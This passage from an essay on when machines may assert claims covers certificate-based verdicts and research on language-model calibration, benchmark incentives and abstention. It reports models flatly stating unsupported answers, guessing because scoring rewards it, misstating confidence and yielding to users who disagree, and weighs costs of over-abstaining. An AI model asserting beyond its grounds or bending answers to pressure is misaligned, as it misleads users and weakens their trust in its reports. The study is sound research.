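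Lin and Kelly's alternative compares the possible answers in pairs. One answer beats another if it is more than, say, four times as probable. The agent rules out every beaten answer and believes that one of the rest is true. At first "neither" is out, because Nogot is six times as probable. Once Nogot is excluded, Havit is only three times as probable as "neither", so both stay in. To revise its beliefs, the robot removes the answers that new evidence excludes and checks which of the others are still beaten by a remaining rival. It doesn't need the probabilities for this, because conditioning never changes the odds between the remaining answers. After the self-test, this robot would give a better answer than the one from Leitgeb's spheres. It would say only that the gauge or the light is faulty, since the gauge is only twice as likely to be the faulty one.

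The odds rule is also a flawed guide to assertion because, as Shear and Fitelson note, it lets an agent believe claims with arbitrarily low credences. Suppose one fault has a probability of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each. The first is a hundred times as probable as any other, so the robot believes it has found the fault, and it will be wrong nine times in ten. The designer could require a minimum credence for unhedged assertions. But two claims might each meet the minimum while their conjunction fell below it, so the robot could assert each claim but not the conjunction, even though it believed all three.

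All of these rules use only credences, so they treat the program that judged a bearing by the factory's odds the same as the one that measured its vibration. Lara Buchak, whose argument Genin discusses, thinks rational belief also depends on the kind of evidence. You may believe that a blue bus hit your parked car on the word of a witness who is right 90% of the time, but not merely because 90% of the buses in the area are blue. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, likewise denies that rational belief can be stably high credence.

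## Should the agent have to show its grounds?

All the rules so far depend on something inside the robot that the engineer can't see, such as its log, its ranks or its credences. When the robot says "the light works", she can't tell whether it followed its rule, broke it, or had no rule.

### What one program may tell another

Designers of communicating programs ran into this problem long before today's chatbots. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, wrote standards to let programs from different makers exchange messages. Under the standard in FIPA (2002), agent i may *inform* agent j that p only if

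Bᵢ p ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼ p ∨ Uifⱼ p).

In words, i must believe p and must not already believe that j has an opinion, firm or tentative, on whether p is true. The standard also covers denying and abstaining. If j asks whether p is true, i replies "p" if it believes p and "not p" if it believes the opposite. If i knows nothing about the matter, it sends a refusal.

Under the standard's belief norm, an agent need only believe what it asserts, so a robot with an empty log may pass on a groundless belief. The norm is also very hard to enforce from outside, because a program can send "the light works" without believing it, and the message looks the same as a sincere one. The standard leaves the receiver to decide how far to trust the sender's sincerity and reliability.

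Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, replace the private condition with a public one. They call a claim "grounded" for a group when its members have publicly expressed and accepted it, whatever they privately think. A speaker may then inform its hearers that p if the conversation so far meets four conditions:

- the speaker hasn't already expressed a belief in p
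- the speaker hasn't said that it doesn't believe p
- the hearers haven't expressed a belief in p
- the hearers haven't said that they don't believe p.

Anyone with a transcript can check a speaker's public commitments. Once the speaker asserts p, the group has publicly established that the speaker believes p. Hearers may suspect a lie, but they can't deny that the speaker has committed itself. The group establishes p itself only when all its members publicly accept it.

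Suppose agent 0 privately thinks that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 that 2 isn't, and 1 agrees. Then 2 joins the conversation, 0 says that 2 is smart, and both the others agree. The logic allows the group of two to have established one claim and the group of three the opposite. But it doesn't allow any agent to inform a group that the group has already established p, because every member already knows whether it has. A robot therefore can't establish a claim by announcing that everybody agrees.

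Public agreement is different from grounding in observations. Three robots can publicly agree that the light works when none of them has looked at it. Conversely, a robot with 24 matching readings may have excellent grounds that nobody has heard about. The engineer can catch a robot contradicting itself by reading the transcript, but to catch a groundless claim she needs to see what the robot based it on.

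### No verdict without a certificate

Jülich proposes that a machine in a high-stakes domain should be allowed to assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. A domain is high-stakes if the machine's outputs can affect public debate or people's health, liberty, legal status or comparable interests.

Each claim gets one of three statuses: licensed assertion, licensed denial, or Undetermined. A claim is Undetermined when the available certificates support both sides or neither. This status concerns what the machine may say, so an Undetermined claim can still be true.

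The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that one may assert a mathematical statement only after proving it by a construction. Until someone shows whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, Brouwer wouldn't let anyone assert even that it either does or doesn't. To assert that something exists, one has to produce an example. Jülich applies this requirement to machine speech without adopting Brouwer's view of truth. The resulting norm is stricter than the knowledge and reasonable-belief norms, which can let a speaker assert on indirect grounds that some official took a bribe, even if the speaker can't say which one.

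A certificate has to connect two kinds of entitlement, internal entitlement and public standing. Internal entitlement concerns the system's own computations, for example that a score lies between 0.81 and 0.86 regardless of rounding errors. For claims about the world, the system needs public standing, which requires records, testimony or official findings whose origin and relevance people can challenge. Internal entitlement is never enough for public standing, because a system can calculate correctly from a document that has no authority. The evidence must also be relevant to the case. An authentic committee report about a different oil lease would pass every check on its source but wouldn't support any claim about this one.

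For measured quantities, Jülich's rule depends on the whole range of values that the evidence allows. Suppose a pump counts as hot at 80 degrees or more, and the robot's gauge is never wrong by more than 2 degrees.

| Reading | Possible temperatures | "The pump is hot" |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 82 to 86 | Assert |
| 77 | 75 to 79 | Deny |
| 81 | 79 to 83 | Undetermined |

A robot that relied only on the reading would say "hot" at 81. Under Jülich's rule, it must return Undetermined and give a reason, in this case that its bounds are too wide. Other possible reasons are missing public evidence, a defective certificate, too little time or computing power, and certificates supporting both answers.

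### What follows from promising an answer every time

A customer might prefer a system that always gives a certified yes or no. Jülich's design lemma states what guaranteeing this involves. Let p be the property the system decides, and let the system's scope be the set of cases it will handle.

- The system is *binary-total* if, for every case in its scope, it stops within its budget of time and computing and returns either an assertion or a denial.
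- It is *certificate-sound* if every assertion comes with an adequate certificate that establishes p, and every denial with one that establishes not-p.
- A *witnessed decision procedure* stops within the same budget for every case in the scope and returns one side together with an adequate certificate for it.

According to the lemma, any system that is both binary-total and certificate-sound yields a witnessed decision procedure. Jülich assumes that each run leaves a finite record, that a program can always finish checking the certificates in it, and that the budget covers this checking. A certificate for denying p must also refute p, so a note that nobody managed to establish p doesn't count.

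The proof takes four steps:

1. Run the system on any case in its scope. Because it is binary-total, it stops and returns an assertion or a denial.
2. Because it is certificate-sound, the record of the run contains an adequate certificate for that side.
3. The record is finite and every check finishes, so a program can search the record and find the certificate.
4. The program returns the side and the certificate. It can do this for every case in the scope, so it is a witnessed decision procedure.

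So where no such procedure exists, no system can be both binary-total and certificate-sound. The robot has no such procedure with its present gauge, because a reading from 78 up to 82 doesn't settle the question. If the engineer insists on a yes or no every time, the robot's designer can buy a better gauge. Without one, the robot has to issue some verdicts without certificates, treat "not shown to be hot" as "not hot", or exclude temperatures near 80 from its job. Jülich prefers to keep the scope unchanged and let the system answer "Undetermined".

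The lemma is a modest result because it follows mostly from its definitions. It doesn't show that any particular question is undecidable. A system that only looks up names in a complete official register could be both binary-total and certificate-sound. The lemma also doesn't show that machines ought to present certificates, a premise Jülich has to defend separately. Certified verdicts can still be false if the records behind them are false. Jülich doesn't apply the lemma to the paper's main example, a political scandal, because official findings there can conflict without either of them proving its conclusion.

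### A bribe of at least $500,000

In this fictional example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he leased out federal oil reserves. A publicly declared standard breaks the charge into parts, and the chatbot may assert the charge only if certificates establish every part. At first there are only rumours and incomplete records. Later, a congressional committee publishes a report based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony.

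| What the standard requires | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | Established | Established |
| He awarded the leases | Established | Established |
| He received a benefit | Records incomplete | Established |
| The lease terms were below market value | No valuation | Established |
| The benefit was worth at least $500,000 | $300,000 to $800,000 | $760,000 to $840,000 |
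| He gave the terms in exchange for the benefit | No official finding | Established by the committee |

Before the report, an ordinary chatbot might answer "It is likely that he did." Jülich would forbid this answer because readers would take it as a verdict on the charge before anyone had established the exchange. The chatbot should instead return Undetermined and list what is missing. After the report, it may assert that the secretary's conduct meets the declared standard for serious corruption, and attach the certificate.

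A citizen may then accept everything the committee found and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. The threshold matters because it can change the chatbot's answer even when the evidence stays the same. If it were $800,000, the final range would include amounts above and below it, and the chatbot would have to return to Undetermined. At $850,000, this payment would be too small, but the chatbot still couldn't deny the charge, because some other payment might qualify.

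The charge is harder to deny than to assert because a single qualifying payment can establish it, while refuting it means ruling out every possible payment. An innocent official could therefore remain "Undetermined" for years, which might look like lasting suspicion. Jülich suggests that the system also assess specific allegations, each naming one act and one payment, since disproving any necessary part of such an allegation refutes it.

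Certificates may also rest on statistical guarantees. The designer then has to limit the error both for each part and for the whole verdict, as with a long report.

### An answer from a tool is not yet an observation

An agent can't show grounds that it hasn't kept, and language models are poorly suited to keeping them. Saxena's *Assertion without a speaker* (2026), as Jülich describes it, treats the beliefs we form from a model's output as based on an instrument reading rather than testimony. Nothing attaches what Saxena calls "the address of a ground" to a particular output. On this view, a user should ask how often such readings are right.

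*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes models as inheriting the artifacts of people's testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who made a claim, where the claim came from, or what would defeat it. If so, asking a model where it learned a claim is a bad way to get a certificate, and the system has to store its sources separately.

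Many current systems let a model call tools such as databases, sensors or other models, which creates a new way to lose track of sources. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes systems that record whatever a tool returns as an observation. Suppose a robot's language model lists a worn bearing as a possible fault and calls a "bearing expert" tool, which is just another language model. If the tool returns "worn", the robot stores "the bearing is worn" alongside its thermometer readings and then asserts it without qualification, though nobody has examined the bearing.

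Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem about such systems makes three assumptions. The system treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable, it accepts all tool results as observations, and it lets model-generated claims influence which claims it may assert. A claim can then be licensed by another claim produced in the same way, which they call self-licensing. Using a better model to produce the supporting claim doesn't remove the problem. They propose labelling every tool as an observer (a sensor or a database query), a computation on existing observations (such as sorting), or a generator of new claims, and never storing a generator's output as an observation.

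The labels are a good idea, but Romanchuk and Bondar go too far in treating a generator's output as weak support however good the generator is. If engineers have tested the bearing expert, its answer is evidence. The robot can record "the expert answered 'worn'", much as Boutilier and colleagues separate observing p from p's being true. Suppose 10% of bearings are worn, and the expert says "worn" for 90% of worn bearings and 20% of sound ones. After one such answer, the robot's credence that the bearing is worn should be

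0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

A robot that stored the answer as an observation would have treated a credence of 1/3 as if it were close to 1. Asking again can make this error worse if the robot counts the repeated answers as independent. Three "worn" answers would then raise its credence to 0.91, enough for a flat assertion at a threshold of 0.9. But if the expert always repeats itself, the second and third answers add no evidence, and the credence should stay at 1/3.

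It isn't quite enough to label tools, because a database may contain entries that another model wrote. Each claim has to keep its label as it moves between systems. The networks that Srivastava proposes in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* could help with this by recording how people, models and texts contributed to one another. Even a correct source label doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. Jülich therefore requires a check, independent of the model that extracted the claim, that the cited finding matches what the certificate attributes to it.

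### Why not settle for reliability?

People rely on thermometers without seeing a certificate for each reading, so it isn't obvious why a chatbot that is nearly always right should have to justify each answer. Jülich replies that reliability belongs to a process or a class of outputs, and doesn't show what supports a particular claim. Suppose a system answers 980 routine questions correctly but only ten of 20 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 99%, but someone with an unusual question has only an even chance of getting a correct answer. A thermometer's readings are all of one kind, and its maker can test it over its whole range. Saxena's comparison with instruments suggests that a chatbot's record may itself be a decent ground for an answer if it covers enough similar questions.

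However, the citizen could not learn from any accuracy record whether $500,000 is the right threshold. A chatbot that agreed with congressional committees 99% of the time would still hide the choice of threshold. This is Jülich's better argument, but it applies to questions whose standards people dispute, so it gives the engineer little reason to demand a certificate for "the pump is hot".

*The epistemological consequences of llms* (2025) raises the broader worry that models pass on claims people have already justified, but the models themselves lack the reflective knowledge that comes with reasons. People who rely on them may end up with fewer reasons of their own. Certificates would help only if someone read them. Jülich cites an experiment on political searches by Knor and colleagues, in which cues such as cited sources didn't make people significantly more likely to check an answer.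 The main readers of certificates would probably be auditors, journalists and opponents in a dispute.

A weaker remedy is to make the system state its uncertainty. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer flatly, so its users have no warning that 15 are wrong. According to Jülich, Wu's *From capability to assertability* (2026) proposes judging systems by whether their claims are fit to present, as well as by what they can do. Wu would have the system qualify its claim where support is limited.

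Jülich thinks a qualification isn't enough if the hedged claim still works as a verdict. That seems right for "he is probably corrupt", which can ruin someone who isn't part of the conversation. The objection is much less convincing for "the pump is probably hot". The engineer has to act either way, and a hedge with a stated reason helps her more than "Undetermined" would.

### What the demand would cost

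Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 970 right. It can produce certificates for 600 of its answers, and 597 of those are right. If it gives only certified answers, its errors fall from 30 to 3, but it also withholds 373 correct answers. With 1 point for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for silence, the certificate rule does better only if

27k > 373,

so k must be above about 14. A false public accusation could well do that much more harm than a true one does good. Most errors in everyday advice do not, which is a reason to restrict the rule to high stakes.

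But high stakes sometimes favour speaking. Someone with chest pain who asks a chatbot whether it is a heart attack needs a quick response, but the chatbot will rarely have a certificate. Jülich separates what a system may claim from what anyone should do. The chatbot can say that it can't tell whether this is a heart attack and still advise calling an ambulance as a precaution. Pearl's condition for advice likewise lets a robot recommend switching off a pump that it doesn't believe is hot.

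Institutions need similar rules for acting without a verdict. If a benefits office must decide a claim by a legal deadline, someone must decide in advance whether the office will pay, refuse or send the case to a person when its system returns Undetermined. Otherwise officials can use that status as an excuse for delay. People whose records are thin or inaccurate may get an Undetermined result more often than others, so Jülich wants operators to track how often each group gets one.

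A low rate of Undetermined answers isn't necessarily a good sign either. An operator can lower the rate by obtaining records that settle old cases, or by declaring the hard questions out of scope. Jülich therefore asks for outside audits of the scope and thresholds, and for controls on changing them.

### Who sets the standard of proof?

Whoever writes the declared standard has a lot of power, because it determines much of what the machine may say. Jülich assigns this job to legal, democratic or professional bodies, not the machine. The certificate lets readers see the standard but doesn't ensure that it is fair. If the secretary's allies controlled the committee, its finding might still meet the standard, and the chatbot would repeat a corrupt verdict with a certificate attached.

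People will have reasons to attempt this. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes public assertions as resting on chains of testimony, inference and institutional certification, which agents can distort for private gain. If certificates are required, such agents can see which link to attack. Critics can also see where to look, provided they are free to challenge the committee and somebody outside it will listen.

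### A stricter rule for machines than for people

Journalists don't have to attach a certificate to each claim, but people do expect some disclosure from one another. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure* (2026) reports experiments in which listeners expected speakers to signal that they were relying on a report when their evidence was less direct than the context suggested, but not when it was more direct. By that standard, which is much less demanding than Jülich's, a robot that hasn't looked at the light and is repeating another robot's report should say so.

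Jülich justifies the heavier duty by the difference in accountability. A journalist is an identifiable person who can suffer for a false claim through corrections, lawsuits and loss of reputation. A chatbot's verdict may reach millions of people without anyone clearly facing those consequences. Butlin and Viebahn would add that the chatbot itself can't be punished. Jülich argues that if nobody will have to answer for a claim later, people should be able to challenge its grounds when the machine makes it.

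The same facts could support the opposite conclusion. *Anonymous Assertions* (2013) argues that where speakers can easily escape responsibility, speakers and hearers may rightly expect less of one another. Readers could then give a chatbot's claims less weight, as they would those in an unsigned note. But they may not discount the claims enough. Jülich cites experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which language models shifted voters' preferences mainly by supplying factual claims, some of them false. If people respond to a chatbot as they would to an informed speaker, lowering the standard leaves them more likely to accept false claims.

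The argument from accountability doesn't depend on the speaker being a machine, since it would apply equally to an anonymous human account with millions of readers. It loses some force if a company accepts liability for each of its chatbot's answers, though Jülich would still want the certificate, because accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't supply grounds for it. The case for full certificates is strongest where a verdict reaches many people, can seriously harm someone, and no identifiable person is accountable for it. The pump robot has one hearer and a known manufacturer. It can meet the engineer's need by showing her the 24 readings and letting her take another one herself.

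## Do language models keep what they say within what they have grounds for?

A language model that answers from memory has no log of readings like the pump robot's. To study whether it says more than it has grounds for, researchers mostly use four proxies for its epistemic state: the probabilities it gives to words, the agreement among its answers when the same question is repeated, the confidence it states, and signals inside the network.

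### Word probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes these probabilities towards calibration. Later training can undo this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive versions of four open models. Their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points when developers trained them to prefer some answers to others, though their accuracy hardly changed.

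A model with calibrated probabilities can still assert things it lacks grounds for. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and sensibly gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then picks a date at random and states it, it flatly asserts something in which its credence is only 1/365. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

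Asking a model the same question several times can reveal this kind of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Agreement is less informative when a model repeats the same mistakes. The same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1. If a model always gives one of two wrong answers, two of its answers will agree at least half the time, so a check that compares two answers would often pass a false one.

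A user can also ask the model how confident it is, but some models' replies are much less reliable than others'. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for a confidence score with each answer to questions about little-known facts. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 17 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 53 for Llama 3 8B.

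### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for wrong answers, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 0, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing falsehoods. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they tend to select models that guess.

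*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column adds the score each model would get per 100 questions if it lost 1 point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
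|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had lost the first comparison only by holding back. (With a penalty of 1, both would still have done better by never answering.)

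Models differ a great deal in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark measures this by taking the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Figures quoted in 2026 were 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. On SimpleQA, which has different questions, the same calculation gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

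Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. The 2025 version of this instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and states the penalty for mistakes that matches t in the threshold formula. (It misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) Stating the target avoids an argument about which penalty is correct, because a single model can do well at every target if the question specifies which one applies. The 2026 paper calls this an open rubric.

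The argument explains well why developers might end up with models that guess. It is weaker evidence that new benchmarks would stop the guessing, since nobody has yet shown that a change in scoring led developers to build a more careful model. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks about a medicine's dose expects the model to infer that an error would be serious.

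### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. With few exceptions, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, telling them the rule also improved their scores, most of all Grok 4's, which rose from 0.02 points per question to 0.22. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models had negative scores, which is worse than a program that always said "I don't know" would have done.

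To follow a stated threshold, a model must have abstention available as a reply, compare the threshold with its probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. In a November 2026 study, Moon tried to find out which of these requirements models fail to meet. Moon tested three successive versions of each of four open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the twelve versions' average abstention rates on the same 500 questions.

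| Prompt | No threshold stated | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold did not. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were closely following a threshold of 0.75.

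A model with very low credences in its answers could decline nearly everything at every threshold and still be following the rule. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and its forced answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time. If its credence in each of those answers was below 0.5, it followed the rule. But low credences alone don't explain the runs without the line, where the model declined at one threshold and answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst version. An agent with settled credences can't do this while following the rule, though Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's credences.

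Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge by showing the model its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether it should give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when these two answered real questions with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Apparently, a model can follow the rule when it is given the probability and still fail to follow it when it has to judge its own answers.

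An ordinary program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, and converted the reply into a probability using answers already known to be right or wrong. The program released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. On average, it released answers to 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% of questions.

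The program's results depend on the questions used to set it up, though. Moon converted the replies using TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. At a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. The earlier robot whose prior for faulty lights came from the wrong factory had the same problem.

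All of Moon's models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the 2026 Kalai paper did respond to the threshold. The evidence suggests that small language models mostly don't respond to stated rules, and that large ones, as of early 2026, responded in the right direction but not nearly enough.

### Adding norms of assertion to the pay-offs

I-CALM (April 2026) is a prompt that combines a request for a confidence score, a stated scoring rule, and five general principles partly inspired by philosophical work on norms of assertion. One principle is "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, answering has the higher expected score when c − (1 − c) > 0.4, which means when c is above 0.7. After each abstention,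 Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a correct answer or an error.

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers on PopQA that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that were right. Zong and colleagues add these shares and subtract 1, which gives a score of 0.44. Removing the principles lowered the score to 0.38, and removing the pay-offs lowered it to 0.33. Without the confidence request, the model answered only a quarter of the questions, and the score fell to 0.30. Zong and colleagues also compared the full prompt with versions that lacked the principles, or both the principles and the reward for abstaining, and it scored best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

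So the principles helped, and for Gemini and Llama they helped more than the reward for abstaining did. But it isn't clear that any model followed the announced rule. The last column of the next table is calculated from the published rates and the pay-offs the models were told about.

| Model with the full prompt | Answered | Right when it answered | Average pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 64.5% | 0.34 |
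| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 67.8% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 48.5% | 0.21 |

A model with accurate credences that answered only when its credence was above 0.7 would be right more than 70% of the time. None of the three models was right that often, and all three would have scored higher by never answering, which scores 0.40. Given a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of questions and got 78% of those right, which would have scored about 0.45. Zong and colleagues regard such frequent abstention as a failure because it withholds more than half of the correct answers, but it was the better policy under their own pay-offs.

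GPT-5 mini followed the pay-offs only loosely, even when they were extreme. When Zong and colleagues raised the loss for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the threshold for answering rose from 0.7 to above 0.99, but about 42% of the model's answers were still wrong. When they instead raised the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points, so that no answer could be worth giving, the model became more cautious but still gave 68% of the answers that it had right. It seems to treat the pay-offs as a general hint about caution rather than compare their sizes.

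For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by stated confidence and withholding the lowest-ranked ones did slightly better than the full prompt at the same abstention rate. The prompt did better for Gemini and much better for Llama.

### What abstaining costs

A model can avoid all errors by saying nothing, so any reduction in errors must be weighed against the correct answers lost. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, September 2026) describes a method in which a model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question, then scores its support for each from 0 to 1. It answers only if the average score is at least 0.9. Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 8.9% with this method. But the models abstained on 12.3% of questions, and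 in 68.7% of those cases ordinary reasoning had given the correct answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler method on SimpleQA, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Their scores without a stated rule show how many correct and wrong answers the method removed. The last column shows how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be, if a correct one earns 1 point, for the method to be worth using.

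| Method and model | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, Gemini 3 Pro | 10 in 100 | 19 in 100 | 0.5 |
| Two answers, GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Two answers, Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Two answers, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| I-CALM, GPT-5 mini | 9 | 35 | 0.2 |
| Şenol's method, TruthfulQA | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Şenol's method, Natural Questions | 3 | 14 | 0.2 |

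In most rows, abstaining withholds few correct answers for each error avoided, because the models got so many of these questions wrong. Where a model is already right 87% of the time, as on TruthfulQA, most of the answers it withholds will be correct unless it is very good at detecting its own errors. Şenol's method detected some of them, withholding about two correct answers for each error avoided, compared with 6.6 if answers had been withheld at random. That tradeoff is reasonable when a false answer could hurt someone, but poor for trivia.

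The TruthfulQA result needs replication. When Şenol asked the questions directly, eight of the eleven models got between 89.0% and 89.2% right, including the small Mistral 7B and the far more capable GPT-5.5. Models that different should not score so alike, so the questions or the scoring may be responsible. The second test gave five models 300 questions from Natural Questions, which have short, open-ended answers.

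A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that an answer has a 90% chance of being right. Şenol says the scores are not calibrated probabilities, and answers that passed the test were right 89.7% of the time on TruthfulQA but only 67.0% of the time on Natural Questions. At thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, the scores hardly affected the result because the models gave so many high ones.

### Signals inside the network

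Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internals of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the score of the most likely token for starting an answer with that of the most likely token for starting a reply like "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the difference between the two scores, which they call the commit-abstain margin, correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

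Some of the questions had no known answer. Others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents missing. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time. So the models do detect that something is missing, but the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

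To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues identified the parts of each network that most influenced the margin, typically about 5% of its components. Those that push towards answering tend to come in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining come later and often can't reverse the decision. When they multiplied the output of the components that push towards answering by ten, the models almost never declined a question they should have answered. Multiplying the output of the components that push towards abstaining by a thousand did not stop the models answering questions they should have declined.

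The researchers also trained a small classifier on the outputs of these components to decide when to abstain. It chose correctly 81% of the time and declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 69% and 32% for the models' own margin. A classifier trained on the same number of other components, chosen at random, did no better than the margin. However, an existing method that reads the network's activations more broadly reached 79%, so the information can also be found outside the identified components.

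This is good evidence that a model can contain a warning sign that its answer does not reflect, like the robot that tells the engineer "yes" while its planner treats a light as unreliable. But Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions whose answers are not in the available material, while the errors in the other experiments here are wrong answers to answerable questions.

### When the user disagrees

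A model's grounds for a fact it learned in training don't change much because a user says the fact is false. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) presented each of 2,000 true claims to seven models three times, once with the user saying the claim was correct, once saying it was incorrect, and once saying they didn't know. The user's statement affected the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini the most. Compared with when the user said they didn't know, its accuracy was over 35% higher when the user said the claim was correct and almost 30% lower when the user said it was incorrect.

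A model can reasonably become less confident when a user disagrees, because the user's word is evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and users are right about such claims 70% of the time. When a user says the claim is false, the odds that it is true fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1, so the model's credence should drop to about 0.63. The model should still say the claim is true, but with less confidence.

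For all seven models, stated confidence was furthest from actual accuracy when the user was wrong, which is when a user most needs an accurate figure. The gap between the best and worst cases was about 68 percentage points for o3-mini and 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Oddly, most of the models kept their verdict more consistently on claims they had judged wrongly in the neutral version than on those they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to people who know little and feel certain. The models may also have learned some falsehoods firmly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

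All seven models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still useful because it keeps the truth of the claim fixed and varies only the pressure on the model.

### Can training teach the rule?

Models obey stated thresholds poorly, and Moon tried to improve this by training OLMo 3 7B. Moon trained the model to answer under a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 only when a separate estimate of its accuracy on that question exceeded the threshold, then tested it at those thresholds and at three others not used in training.

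| Stated threshold | In training? | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

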